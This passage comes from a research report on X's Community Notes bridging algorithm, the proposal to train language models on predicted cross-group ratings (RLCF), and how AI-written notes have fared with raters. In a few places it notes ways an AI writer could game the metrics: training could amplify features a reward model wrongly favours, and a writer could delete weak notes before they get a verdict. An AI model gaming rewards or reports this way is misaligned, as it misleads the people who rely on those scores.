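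The team surveyed 7,387 people in December 2021 to choose between algorithms. Respondents who saw notes picked by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes picked by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. The matrix factorisation notes also scored higher on helpfulness than the baseline methods' notes, by about 10 percentage points among Republicans and about 3 among Democrats. The larger gain among Republicans would be expected if the old rule had favoured notes that Democrats liked.

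In April 2022, a larger survey of 15,935 people tested the chosen algorithm on 46 new notes, and the reduction in agreement was about 26%. The December figure probably overstated the effect, because the team used the same survey to choose the algorithm. The April selection also used a lower threshold than public display requires, so it could include weaker notes. The April survey did not repeat the comparison with the 84% rule, so the evidence that bridging beats voting comes mainly from the December survey and its 38 notes.

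In the April results, nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes at least somewhat helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. However, the notes' effect on how much people agreed with the post did not differ significantly between the parties.

The results also depended on the wording of the question. Notes reduced agreement with a post's main claim, but the researchers found no significant effect on whether respondents judged the post accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept a factual correction and still call the post accurate because they think it expresses a larger truth.

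In a separate experiment on Twitter, users who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the annotated posts. This is good evidence that the notes changed behaviour, but the experiment compared seeing notes with seeing none, so it did not test whether another rule for selecting notes would have worked as well.

### How stable Helpful status is

People keep rating a note after it goes public, and the software keeps recalculating its score. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 437,396 notes with 35 million ratings from the end of 2022 to July 2024. Of these notes, 43,782 reached Helpful status and appeared in public, and 13,202 of those (30.2%) later lost that status.

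Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about politics or health, and less likely from posts about economics or science. They also disappeared more often from posts by verified accounts and accounts with many followers, and more often from posts by left-leaning authors than by right-leaning ones.

The researchers then compared ratings in the four hours before and after each note appeared. Ratings per quarter-hour jumped by 39% when a note appeared. They jumped by 90% for notes that later disappeared and by 17% for those that lasted. Most of the new ratings were favourable, even for the notes that disappeared. But raters whose past ratings resembled the note writer's became more supportive, while raters with opposing records became more negative. The opposing raters supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in this period.

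A note's bridging score can fall even as its total approval rises. In the simplified example, extra Helpful ratings from a side that already rates the note 1 do not raise its intercept. If the other side's average drops from 0.2 to 0.1, the intercept falls from 0.43 to 0.38 and the note is no longer shown.

Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without the opposing raters' later ratings, and the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose substantially. They conclude that polarised or strategic rating, more than poor quality, explains why notes disappear. The rerun supports the claim about polarised or strategic rating better than the claim that poor quality matters less, because removing a note's critics would raise its score whether or not they were right. A rule meant to require agreement across viewpoints should also lower a note's score when one side objects. The researchers offer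 some evidence of bias, since opposing raters became more negative about notes that cited high-quality sources, but they acknowledge that they cannot separate personal bias, ordinary partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation with their data.

The 30.2% figure predates the delay rules in X's March 2025 documentation. Those rules are meant to reduce such reversals, so the current rate may be lower.

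### Notes with few ratings

The penalty on a note's intercept doesn't grow with the number of ratings, but the evidence pulling the intercept away from zero does. Li and Bakker point out that notes with few ratings therefore get systematically lower scores. Suppose a note's ratings are balanced between the sides and would give an intercept of 0.41 without the penalty. With the published penalty weight of 0.15, the intercept is 0.398 with five ratings and 0.409 with 50, so the note qualifies only in the second case.

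The difference seems to be larger in practice. Li and Bakker recalculated scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, which left about eight ratings per note. The average score of human-written notes fell from 0.24 to 0.18, and the share reaching Helpful status fell from 18% to 1.9%. The recalculation covered fewer posts, so the two sets of notes are not identical. A small set of raters is also more likely to lean to one side, and the model then attributes much of their approval to viewpoint.

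This caution makes sense when a few friends could otherwise push a note through. It also disadvantages notes that arrive late or concern posts few raters see, even if everyone who reads the notes finds them helpful.

### What a single line of disagreement leaves out

A rater factor summarises someone's rating history, which may be a poor guide to their beliefs. A committed conservative who rates only notes about football scores and fake animal videos may have a factor near zero. The factor can also change when someone rates differently for reasons unrelated to their views, and a group can try to build a misleading rating history.

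This makes changes in the factors hard to interpret. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after the bridging algorithm replaced majority voting, and found that the estimated positions of both became less polarised. People may have started to write and rate in a less partisan way, or they may have learned which ratings the system rewards. Alimohammadi and colleagues favour the second explanation for a similar shift among minority raters after September 2022, when the programme tied contributors' privileges to agreement with final outcomes.

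The model also gives each rater only one factor. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second, but it reduced the typical prediction error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. With so little data, they preferred the simpler model and expected to add dimensions as the programme grew. The deployed system still uses one factor, according to *Two Fault Lines*. The system's separate topic models allow the main division to differ between subjects, but each also has only one factor.

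A model with a single factor can miss a minority entirely, which again allows majority capture, this time along a division that the model cannot represent. Suppose one rater in ten on each political side belongs to a religious minority and finds a note about its customs insulting. Those raters give the note 0 and everyone else gives it 1. Both sides then average 0.9, so in the simplified example the note has an intercept of 0.73 and a factor of 0, which looks like strong agreement between left and right. The same would happen with any group spread evenly across the main line of disagreement, as long as it made up no more than 43% of each side.

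More factors could reveal such groups, but they need more data per rater and could pick up patterns that are mostly noise. Chuai and colleagues used 200 factors to measure how similar raters were, and their model reproduced the recorded ratings very accurately. However, they tested it on the same ratings they had used to fit it, so the result does not show that raters differ in 200 ways. More factors would also make it harder to decide what counts as agreement, because a note could bridge one division and deepen another.

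A note has an intercept only after people have rated it. To use the intercept as a training reward for unrated drafts, Li and colleagues propose calculating its expected value from the reward model's predicted ratings.

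## Training a model on predicted ratings from a divided community

Li and colleagues present RLCF as a proposal and research agenda, and their paper reports no training run.

### The procedure

The proposal comes down to six steps:

1. A language model, the writer, drafts a note for a post that may be misleading.
2. A reward model predicts how raters with different viewpoints would rate the draft.
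3. The Community Notes formula turns the predicted ratings into an expected note intercept.
4. This expected intercept, perhaps with a bonus for novelty, becomes the draft's reward.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the writer's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make high-reward notes more likely.
6. Human raters judge the writer's new notes, and their ratings become data for further training.

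Li and colleagues leave most details open, including the learning algorithm and the size of the bonus.

For the third step, the raters' own factors and intercepts can stay fixed at the values from their real rating histories. Only the note's two numbers are then unknown, and the best fit comes from

minimise over i_n and f_n: Σ (p_u − μ − i_u − i_n − f_u · f_n)²

where p_u is the predicted rating from rater u and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. Suppose again that μ is 0.17, all rater intercepts are 0, and every rater has a factor of +1 or −1. The reward model gives these probabilities for two drafts:

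| Draft | Side | Helpful (1) | Somewhat Helpful (0.5) | Not Helpful (0) | Expected rating | Expected intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| First | −1 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Revised | +1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Revised | −1 | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.6 | 0.53 |

The revision loses a little approval on the friendly side but gains more on the other, so the reward rises by 0.10. In training, the writer can also earn reward for raising a draft's score from 0.10 to 0.30, although both scores are below the threshold for public display under a post.

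### Why predict individual ratings

A reward model could predict the final bridging score directly. Li and colleagues prefer to predict individual ratings but don't explain why. One advantage is that each note provides many ratings to learn from but only one score. The notes that Chuai and colleagues studied had about 80 ratings each on average.

Training on individual ratings instead of final scores also avoids a bias against late notes, which collect fewer ratings and therefore get lower intercepts. A single Helpful rating has the same value whether a note has five ratings or 500. When Li and Bakker ran an AI writer on X, 66% of the human notes on posts that received both kinds came before the AI notes. The median human note got 51 ratings, and the median AI note got 22. A reward model trained on final scores could therefore learn to penalize the style of AI notes because they tend to be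 late.

Finally, individual predictions show who is likely to object, which a single score hides. If the developer wants to reward only the less satisfied side's rating, they can keep the same predictions and change only the reward formula.

### The reward for novelty

Li and colleagues warn that a note-writing model trained only to maximise the predicted score would quickly settle on a safe, bland style. They suggest also rewarding notes for new styles, framings or ways of researching a question, with human-written notes as examples for the model to learn from.

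For example, suppose a familiar draft has a predicted score of 0.46 and an unusual one has 0.44. Without a novelty bonus, training favours the familiar draft, even though the reward model has seen few notes like the unusual one and may have underrated it. A bonus of 0.05 would put the unusual draft ahead. Human raters could then see more notes of that kind, and their ratings would show whether the prediction was right. Choosing the size of the bonus is hard, since a large one would reward notes for being odd.

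### Supernotes

In an earlier project, *Supernotes*, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) tested the second and third steps with a system that merges several proposed notes into one. At the time, 91% of posts with a proposed note never got a publicly visible one, and useful facts were often scattered across several notes. When a post announced that President Biden would cancel medical debt if re-elected, one volunteer wrote that Biden lacked the authority, and another wrote that his administration planned to ban medical debt from credit reports. The Supernote combined the two points.

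For each post, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 candidate notes from different selections and orderings of the existing notes. A neural network then predicted the probability that an individual rater would give each of the three possible ratings. Its inputs were numerical summaries of the post and the note, plus the rater's factor and intercept. The team trained the network on the oldest 80% of 2.1 million public ratings and tested it on the newest 10%.

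To score a candidate, the system drew a jury of raters at random from the Community Notes data, simulated their ratings and calculated the note intercept. It rejected candidates that contained biased language, speculation or new links, or that ran over 280 characters. The candidate with the highest intercept became the Supernote.

De and colleagues cut the average error in the predicted intercept from 0.16 to 0.09 by drawing each simulated juror's rating at random according to its predicted probability, instead of assigning the most likely rating. If every juror has a 60% chance of choosing Helpful, assigning the most likely rating produces unanimous approval, whereas with random draws about six in ten jurors choose Helpful.

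On posts with more than one note, the simulated jury picked the note with the highest real score 70% of the time, about twice as often as guessing would. Its accuracy was 76% on posts with two notes and 49% on posts with more than three.

The team then showed people 100 posts on which no note had yet reached Helpful status. The 42 American participants, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, each compared the Supernote with the best existing note on 12 of the posts, without knowing which was which.

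| Measure | Supernote | Best existing note |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won | 75.2% | 24.8% |
| Average helpfulness rating (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Average bridging score | 0.32 | 0.24 |

To calculate the bridging scores, De and colleagues estimated each participant's rater factor partly from ratings of ten highly polarising notes. The improvement therefore appears in the scores from the Community Notes formula as well as in the simple vote.

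The average Supernote scored 0.32, below the 0.40 needed for public display, even though the team had included only posts where the predicted score was above that threshold. Each note had only about five ratings, which may have pulled its score down. Picking the highest of 100 predictions also tends to select candidates that the model has overrated.

A follow-up with 20 people and 40 posts compared Supernotes with randomly chosen candidates from the same system. Participants preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time, so the selection step improved the notes. But the team didn't test a version that averaged the jurors' ratings, so the benefit could come mostly from predicting ratings well rather than from the bridging formula.

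### Choosing a draft and changing the writer

Supernotes leaves the weights of GPT-4o-mini unchanged. The jury picks the best of 100 drafts, and the same model then writes another 100 for the next post. RLCF would change the weights so that even a single draft is likely to score well.

Selection can only choose from the drafts the model writes. If one draft in 20 takes a very good approach, a set of 100 will almost certainly include one. If only one in 1,000 does, the chance is about 10%. Training can make a rare approach common, but it can also spread features that the reward model wrongly favours. If the reward model overrates notes that cite a government agency, selection would favour those citations when they occur, whereas training could put them in nearly every note.

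Other systems also improve their output during use without changing the weights of the model that writes it. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, simulates an election among draft statements and revises the winner after participants criticise it, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026).

*Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoNote, which writes notes on health posts and stores lessons from earlier cases. For example, after mishandling a statistic, it can store a reminder to check the original source and retrieve it for the next similar claim. An AI judge preferred EvoNote's notes to human-written ones in 89.6% of cases. The lessons also come from an AI judge's feedback, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can learn from people who disagree.

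### When simulated raters are wrong

De and colleagues report their rating model's accuracy for all raters together, which can hide poor predictions for a small group. If a model predicts 80% of ratings correctly for a group that supplies nine-tenths of the data and 50% for everyone else, its overall accuracy is still 77%.

In RLCF, errors in predicting the smaller group's ratings can affect the reward far out of proportion to the group's share of the data. In the simplified example, the intercept depends equally on each side's average rating, however many raters each side has. If the reward model overestimates one side's average by 0.2, the reward is 0.1 too high, even if that side makes up only a tenth of the raters. Training will then favour notes whose ratings the model overestimates.

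The Supernotes model also represents each rater by only two numbers, a factor and an intercept. Two people with the same numbers always get the same prediction, even if one is a nurse, the other is a farmer, and the note is about vaccines. Like the Community Notes score, this jury would not reflect the distinct views of a religious minority spread evenly across the political spectrum.

If 10% of raters belong to the smaller side, about 12% of random 20-person juries will include none of them. When all jurors share the same factor, the formula cannot separate a note's helpfulness from its appeal to their viewpoint. De and colleagues sampled raters uniformly but suggest that a more polarised jury might suit sensitive political posts.

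A standard check on simulated raters can make this problem worse. It tests whether a simulated rater agrees with human annotators about as well as they agree with one another. *AltRA-Test* (2026) examines such a test in simulations with ten annotators split into two groups. A simulated rater that followed the larger group could pass even when it was somewhat noisier than the humans. One that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even when it was less noisy than the humans. A rater that mixed the two groups equally also passed less often when the groups were unequal. A developer who relies on this test could therefore discard the raters most needed for a bridging reward. Testing each simulated rater against people from the group it represents would avoid this.

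Language models given a description of a person's views are a poor substitute for missing ratings. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested such models as stand-ins for 42 people who had written their opinions on abortion. The models' scores for new statements correlated only weakly with the people's own ratings, even when the models had each person's full opinion. Longer opinions gave better results, so more detailed interviews might help.

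### Biased and ageing data

The number of ratings a note receives also depends on whether the public has seen it. In the data from Chuai and colleagues, the 10% of notes that were shown publicly received 23% of all ratings, or about 183 each, compared with 69 for the others. A model trained on every rating will therefore learn disproportionately from notes that had already won agreement.

Ratings made after a note is displayed also differ from earlier ones, because display attracts supporters and hardens opponents. The later ratings reflect people's reactions to a public correction as well as to its wording. A new draft has not been displayed, so a reward model trained on ratings from both before and after display may predict the wrong response to it. Using only the earlier ratings would avoid this problem but would discard a lot of data.

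The people who rate notes also change over time as volunteers join and leave, and those who stay may rate differently when the platform changes its incentives. The Supernotes model predicted ratings newer than those it had learned from, which is some evidence that its predictions stay accurate. But the test used notes from the ordinary Community Notes pool, not notes from a language model trained to exploit those predictions.

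A model trained with RLCF to write notes would change what raters see. Li and colleagues expect that large numbers of polished AI notes could alter how people rate, and suggest that the scoring algorithm might have to account for whether a human or an AI wrote a note. They also worry that the volume of notes could overwhelm raters.

Fresh human ratings can correct many of these errors, but only for the kinds of notes that people or the model still write. If every AI note has the same cautious tone, new ratings won't show how readers would respond to a blunter note. The novelty bonus would therefore improve the training data as well as the variety of notes, and human writers would remain useful for the same reason.

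### The closest training runs

No published training run appears to have used a bridging score as the reward for free text. X has a custom version of its Grok model that writes notes, but *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) discloses only that the model's training uses information about what people previously found helpful.

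The training runs closest to this setup use survey questions. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained Google's small Gemma-2B model on questions from Pew's global surveys, treating each country as a group. For a question about Germany's influence in the EU, for example, the model had to assign a probability to each answer option. A separate predictor of each country's opinions then scored these probabilities. The researchers compared four ways of combining the scores into one reward: the average, the lowest, the highest, and an adaptive formula that gave more weight to countries whose opinions the model had matched poorly.

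*APPA*, a follow-up by the same researchers, applied the adaptive formula to three models with up to 3 billion parameters. The formula raised the worst-served group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging, and in most settings it kept overall scores higher than a reward based only on that group did.

These runs show that an algorithm can train a model on separate predictions for many groups. But they reward the model for describing opinions, not for writing something that people approve of. If 80% of one country and 20% of another think Germany has too much influence, an answer of 50% is a compromise between two forecasts, without giving either public a text it would endorse. The same predictor also supplies the training rewards and the final test scores, so the results cannot reveal its errors.

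The main fairness measure in both papers is also easy to overread. For each question, it is

1 / (1 + (standard deviation of group scores / average group score)²)

The fairness measure is 0.96 for two groups with scores of 0.6 and 0.4, although one score is 50% higher than the other. It is a perfect 1 if every group scores 0.2. Readers therefore need to see the scores as well when interpreting fairness values near 0.99, which the adaptive formula reached in the first study.

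Other recent runs train models to write free text, but their rewards have no requirement of approval across groups:

- *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses an AI judge that places answers on a scale from left-leaning to right-leaning. The midpoint earns the most, and an unhelpful answer earns nothing.
- *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) rewards answers that cover many perspectives. A model can do well on this without anybody from those perspectives liking the result.
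- *LLUMI* (2026) learns supportive replies from upvotes and downvotes in Reddit's mental health communities, followed by further training on human evaluations. An upvote counts the same whether it comes from a like-minded user or from someone who usually disagrees.

### From notes to community assistants

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister, argues in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025) that the idea should extend well beyond notes. Tang objects that a few companies choose the training data and define good behaviour for people with very different histories and values. In Tang's view, this repeats the mistake of social media platforms that tried to moderate the whole world through central rules. Community Notes improved on this by giving users some of the power over moderation.

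Tang therefore wants assistants tuned to the history, dialect and norms of particular communities. RLCF would reward them for answers that people with opposing views find reasonable. Representative citizen bodies would oversee the system, credentials would show that each participant is a real person, and transparent logs would let outsiders inspect what happened. In a speech, Tang contrasted this approach with personal assistants, which face commercial pressure to flatter users because unhappy subscribers stop paying.

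The essay's main example comes from Taiwan, where scammers used AI-generated ads that impersonated celebrities. The government sent 200,000 random text messages asking for ideas, and 447 citizens chosen to mirror the population deliberated in groups of ten. Tang reports that parliament unanimously supported new laws within months and that the scam ads were gone by 2025. This is evidence that a representative panel can find common ground on a divisive problem. It is weaker evidence for RLCF, because the citizens talked to each other and helped shape a law, whereas RLCF trains a model on ratings that people give separately. Tang describes the essay's proposals as tools already in use, which is true of citizen deliberation but goes beyond the published evidence on RLCF.

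Local assistants would also raise a new question about who belongs to the community. An assistant for a town where 90% of people share a religion could learn the town's norms and still serve the other 10% badly. A bridging reward would help only if the ratings showed the division between the two groups.

### What conversation would require

Many people can rate the same short Community Note, but a chatbot's answer is usually private, and two people rarely ask exactly the same question. To measure approval across groups, developers would need people from each side to rate the same answers to a shared set of prompts.

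Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected data of this kind for *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They adapted 200 prompts, some neutral and some highly charged, from Reddit posts on 20 disputed American political issues, and generated eight answers to each. The 7,434 participants stated their position on an issue before rating an answer, so the researchers knew which side each rating came from. On average, about 19 people rated each answer. That is useful for comparing types of answers, but it is little data for predicting how a particular person will respond to a new one.

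The relevant sides also change with the issue. Stray and colleagues found that opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to the main liberal–conservative divide. A single rater factor could therefore bring together raters from left and right who all agree about the death penalty. Stray and colleagues define the two sides separately for each issue, using a standard survey question, and suggest that later work could find the divisions from public opinion data or legislative votes instead of choosing them by hand.

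Maximum equal approval, the standard Stray and colleagues use, could provide a reward for training, though their study does not train a model. One version would use the lower of the two sides' approval scores, much like MaxMin. Since people cannot rate every draft during training, Stray and colleagues propose building synthetic respondents and validating them against the human ratings. These respondents would have to predict each side's ratings accurately on each issue, including for answers unlike any in the original survey.

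Ratings of single answers would still not show how a model behaves over a longer exchange. A user might start with a neutral question about immigration and then press the model to agree with them over the next ten messages, so raters would need to judge whole conversations. The developer would also have to decide which conversations need cross-group approval, since some, such as a request to fix a spreadsheet, have no opposing sides.

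## How AI-written notes have fared with raters on X

X lets language models write Community Notes and publishes human volunteers' ratings of those notes. At least one of these models learned from what people had found helpful, so the ratings are the closest available evidence of how RLCF might work in practice. They are hard to interpret because several filters remove most drafts before any rater sees them.

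### How AI writers qualify

Since September 2025, members of the public have been able to connect an AI writer to Community Notes through a programming interface, which Miller and colleagues describe in detail. The interface supplies posts that users have flagged as possibly misleading, for example by requesting a note or asking Grok, X's language model, whether a post is true. The AI writer sends back proposed notes. Raters see these notes labeled as AI-written, and the usual scoring algorithm decides whether they appear publicly.

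A new writer must first pass three automatic tests on its 50 latest notes. At least 95% must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse. The third test uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model trained on past rating tags and outcomes to predict whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that reached Helpful status, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile. Of the 65 accounts that began the tests, 32 went on to publish a note for rating.

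After that, the number of notes a writer can submit each day depends mainly on its hit rate:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all recent notes

A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Among human writers' notes with enough ratings to judge, an average of 10.4% are rated Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful. A bot with that record would have a hit rate of 1.4% and could submit only about five notes a day. If raters reject eight of a writer's last ten decided notes, the writer's limit drops to two notes a day.

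The quota rewards operators for winning agreement across viewpoints, but it doesn't change the model's weights. Operators can still learn from community feedback and rewrite their prompts after a week of poor ratings.

### Inside the Community Writer

The largest user of the interface is the Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues built and run at SpaceXAI, the company that operates Community Notes. It must pass the same tests and obey the same quotas as other AI writers. Two models research each post, and each writes up to three drafts or declines to write any. One is the general-purpose Grok 4.20, which gets a detailed prompt, and the other is CN Grok, which was further trained on Community Notes data and gets a shorter prompt. The system's other components choose posts or remove notes.

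| Stage | Component | Community data it uses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing posts | Notable Post Model | Which past posts received a Helpful note | Skips posts unlikely to receive one |
| Drafting | CN Grok | What people previously found helpful | Writes drafts |
| Drafting | Grok 4.20 | No special training disclosed | Writes drafts |
| Selecting | ClaimOpinion | Rating tags and note outcomes | Picks each writer's best draft |
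| Rejecting | Helpfulness Rejector | Community Notes data | Blocks drafts unlikely to become Helpful |
| Rejecting | Recent Context Rejector | 100 recent Helpful notes and 100 that failed | Blocks drafts that repeat recent mistakes |
| Rejecting | Screenshot Rejector | None | Blocks drafts whose sources don't support claims about images or video |
| Deleting | Deletion Model | Live ratings, grouped by rater factor | Withdraws notes that are likely to fail |

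The largest feed contained 682,889 posts over four weeks in June 2026. The Notable Post Model kept about 117,000 of them, and the writers produced drafts for 76,787. The system submitted notes on only 8,981 posts, so raters never saw a note on 88% of the posts with drafts. Of the posts with submitted notes, 946 got a Helpful note.

Most of the community data is used as a filter, as in *Supernotes*. CN Grok is the only case where it changes the weights of a model that writes notes. The Helpfulness Rejector is also a Grok model further trained on Community Notes data, and it works roughly like a reward model. But Miller and colleagues describe it only as blocking finished drafts, and don't say whether its predictions also served as a reward in training CN Grok.

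### What CN Grok was trained to do

According to Miller and colleagues, training on what people found helpful improves CN Grok's research, judgment and presentation. They don't state the training objective, and their description fits at least three procedures that would favour different notes.

CN Grok could have learned through supervised training, without a reward, to imitate notes that reached Helpful status. This would still teach the model some of what earns endorsement across groups, because notes need it to get that status.

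Training could also have rewarded the model for the predicted share of raters who mark a note Helpful, but that would have let a majority capture the signal.

Finally, the reward could have been the predicted note intercept or the chance of Helpful status, which would be RLCF as Li and colleagues proposed it. X has released the Community Writer's code and prompts, including the training code for the Notable Post Model and the Deletion Model, but Miller and colleagues don't mention a similar release for CN Grok.

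### Results for June 2026

X paused updates to the Community Writer from 2 to 29 June 2026 so that the measurements would describe a single version. In that period it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that reached Helpful status, and its notes received 22% of all ratings. All other writers together therefore needed nearly four times as many ratings for each Helpful note.

Better writing is only one possible reason. The Deletion Model checks ratings every minute and can withdraw a note after as few as three ratings, so weak notes stop using up raters' time. Other writers' weak notes can keep collecting ratings for days. The Notable Post Model also helps the system avoid posts where few people would rate a note.

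The Community Writer also benefits from speed. When it and someone else both wrote notes on a post, it had the first surviving note 60% of the time. Its notes received 55% of all views of Helpful notes, slightly more than their share of those notes.

Among posts with a Helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% had notes only from people. Miller and colleagues infer from the 42% that human contributors saw no need to propose an alternative. But some contributors may not have seen the post, and others may have left it alone because it already had a note. The 30% shows that people still cover many posts that AI writers miss or decline.

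Miller and colleagues have a stake in the outcome, but outsiders can check the basic counts against X's public data. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. Readers can't tell from these counts why the notes succeeded, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't adjust for differences in the feeds that AI writers use.

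### A prompted writer on the same posts

Li and Bakker compared AI and human notes more closely by running their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. The study covers 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

This AI note writer was not trained on community feedback. Grok-4-fast searched for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was needed and then wrote it. The prompts specified sources from the left, centre and right, and notes that people with different viewpoints would find helpful. The system wrote no note for 29.0% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and for another 6.9% because there was too little evidence.

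Li and Bakker fitted a statistical model to the individual ratings, scored 0, 0.5 or 1 as usual. It allows for some raters being more generous than others and some notes being better than others, and it lets the gap between AI and human notes vary with the rater factor f (negative on the left, positive on the right). The estimated advantage of AI notes is

0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

At the centre, where f is 0, this is about 10 percentage points. The squared term shrinks the advantage towards both extremes, and the middle term makes it shrink faster on the right.

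| Rater factor | Estimated AI advantage (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | +10 |
| 0 | +10 |
| +0.5 | +1 |
| +1 | −17 |

The figures at the ends of the curve are the least reliable, since the formula forces the data into a smooth shape. Simple averages are more favourable to AI notes among right-leaning raters. The average AI note got Helpful ratings from 73.1% of these raters, compared with 67.5% for the average human note. The gap was wider among left-leaning raters (79.6% against 68.1%) and widest in the centre (89.6% against 76.8%). By both methods, AI notes gained least with right-leaning raters.

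Even so, 13.07% of the AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this gap to timing. AI writers could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, and late notes score lower because they collect fewer ratings.

To test this explanation, they compared notes written within an hour of each other on the same post. The gap nearly vanished: 21.6% of AI notes and 22.8% of human notes reached Helpful status, though only 190 AI notes had a close enough match. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the rates were 27.9% for AI notes and 27.0% for human notes. This second comparison is weaker evidence because only 42% of AI notes had that many ratings, compared with 64% of human notes. Notes attract ratings when they are shown publicly, so the AI notes that reached 30 ratings may have been unusually successful.

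Timing can therefore explain most of the deficit, but AI notes don't have a large lead in Helpful status even after correcting for it. Their advantage also looks smaller when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. The two notes got the same rating in 71.0% of those 21,978 comparisons, the AI note did better in 15.8%, and the human note did better in 13.2%. When each post counted equally, the AI note had the higher bridging score in 46.4% of pairs, which is statistically indistinguishable from half.

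Raters' optional tags suggest what they liked and disliked. On posts with both AI and human notes, raters who found a note at least somewhat helpful praised the sources of AI notes more often than those of human notes (58.2% against 51.2%). Less satisfied raters were less likely to call AI notes argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%), but more likely to think no note was needed (36.6% against 25.7%). The AI writer sometimes took jokes, satire or personal opinions literally and corrected them.

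### Seven months of AI notes

The first bots made some obvious mistakes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes one note that failed to account for Donald Trump's second term as president. Raters kept it from the public, but that safeguard is incomplete because contributors can see notes still under review. When a bot wrongly claimed that footage of a Boston protest dated from 2017, somebody took a screenshot of the proposed note. The note never reached Helpful status, but Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

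*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) covers all AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026, with 31,464 AI notes from 24 accounts and 392,451 human notes. Purnell did the study for the R Street Institute, a think tank that uses the results to argue against government rules on content moderation.

| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Reached Helpful status | 18.0% | 8.9% |
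| Helpful share of notes with a final verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used per Helpful note | 304 | 908 |

The first row seems to contradict Li and Bakker's study, in which AI notes did worse than human ones. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of posts. AI writers work from posts that users have already flagged, whereas people can write about anything. In Purnell's data, 17.6% of human notes didn't call the post misleading, an option that AI writers lack, and many others warned about cryptocurrency scams. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, human notes reached Helpful status 18.0% of the time, about twice the rate Purnell found for human notes in general.

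The second row leaves out notes that never got enough ratings, so Purnell presents it as a purer measure of quality. But it also leaves out notes that the algorithm holds back because their support comes mainly from one political side, and a test of cross-group endorsement needs to count those notes as failures. If a writer produced 100 notes, of which 10 became Helpful, 2 became Not Helpful and 60 pleased only one side, its success rate among notes with a verdict would be 83%. A writer could also raise this rate by deleting weak notes before they get a verdict.

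The same problem affects Purnell's estimate that another 6,193 AI notes would have become Helpful if raters had reviewed all 7,040 that were short of ratings. The estimate assumes that these notes would have become Helpful at the same rate as notes that received a verdict, but raters may have ignored many of the 7,040 because the post or the note was uninteresting.

AI notes didn't obviously crowd out human ones, since people kept writing about 60,000 to 70,000 notes a month from September to February while AI output rose from 93 to 8,109. Unnecessary corrections were a problem for AI writers in general. Half of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes included the complaint that no note was needed, compared with 42% of those on human notes.

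### When raters suggest changes

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and then revises it using ratings and written suggestions from contributors. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* quotes X's promise that users can watch a note "get better in real time". The feedback applies to a single note, and nothing published shows that it changes how Grok writes later ones.

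*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. On average, both the final version and the best version had higher bridging scores than the first draft, and notes with more revisions improved more. Some of this improvement may be due to chance, because the system replaces low-scoring notes sooner, and a note that scored low by bad luck will tend to do better next time even if the revision adds nothing. The study had no comparison group of notes that Grok revised without human suggestions.

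Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% by people alone. A shortage of raters is one likely reason, since half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer, even counting everyone who had rated any version. The posts may also have been harder or less visible, since 76.5% of them had no other kind of note.

Participants were more politically polarised than other raters and had rated far more notes, and 83.3% had already earned the right to write notes. Suggestions from raters with extreme factors were associated with smaller improvements. An AI system also decides which suggestions to adopt. The researchers estimate that new versions incorporated 37.7% of criticisms of sources but only 1.2% of value judgements. This selection may well produce better notes, but it means contributors influence the text only when the system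 adopts their suggestions.

### How to test the effect of training

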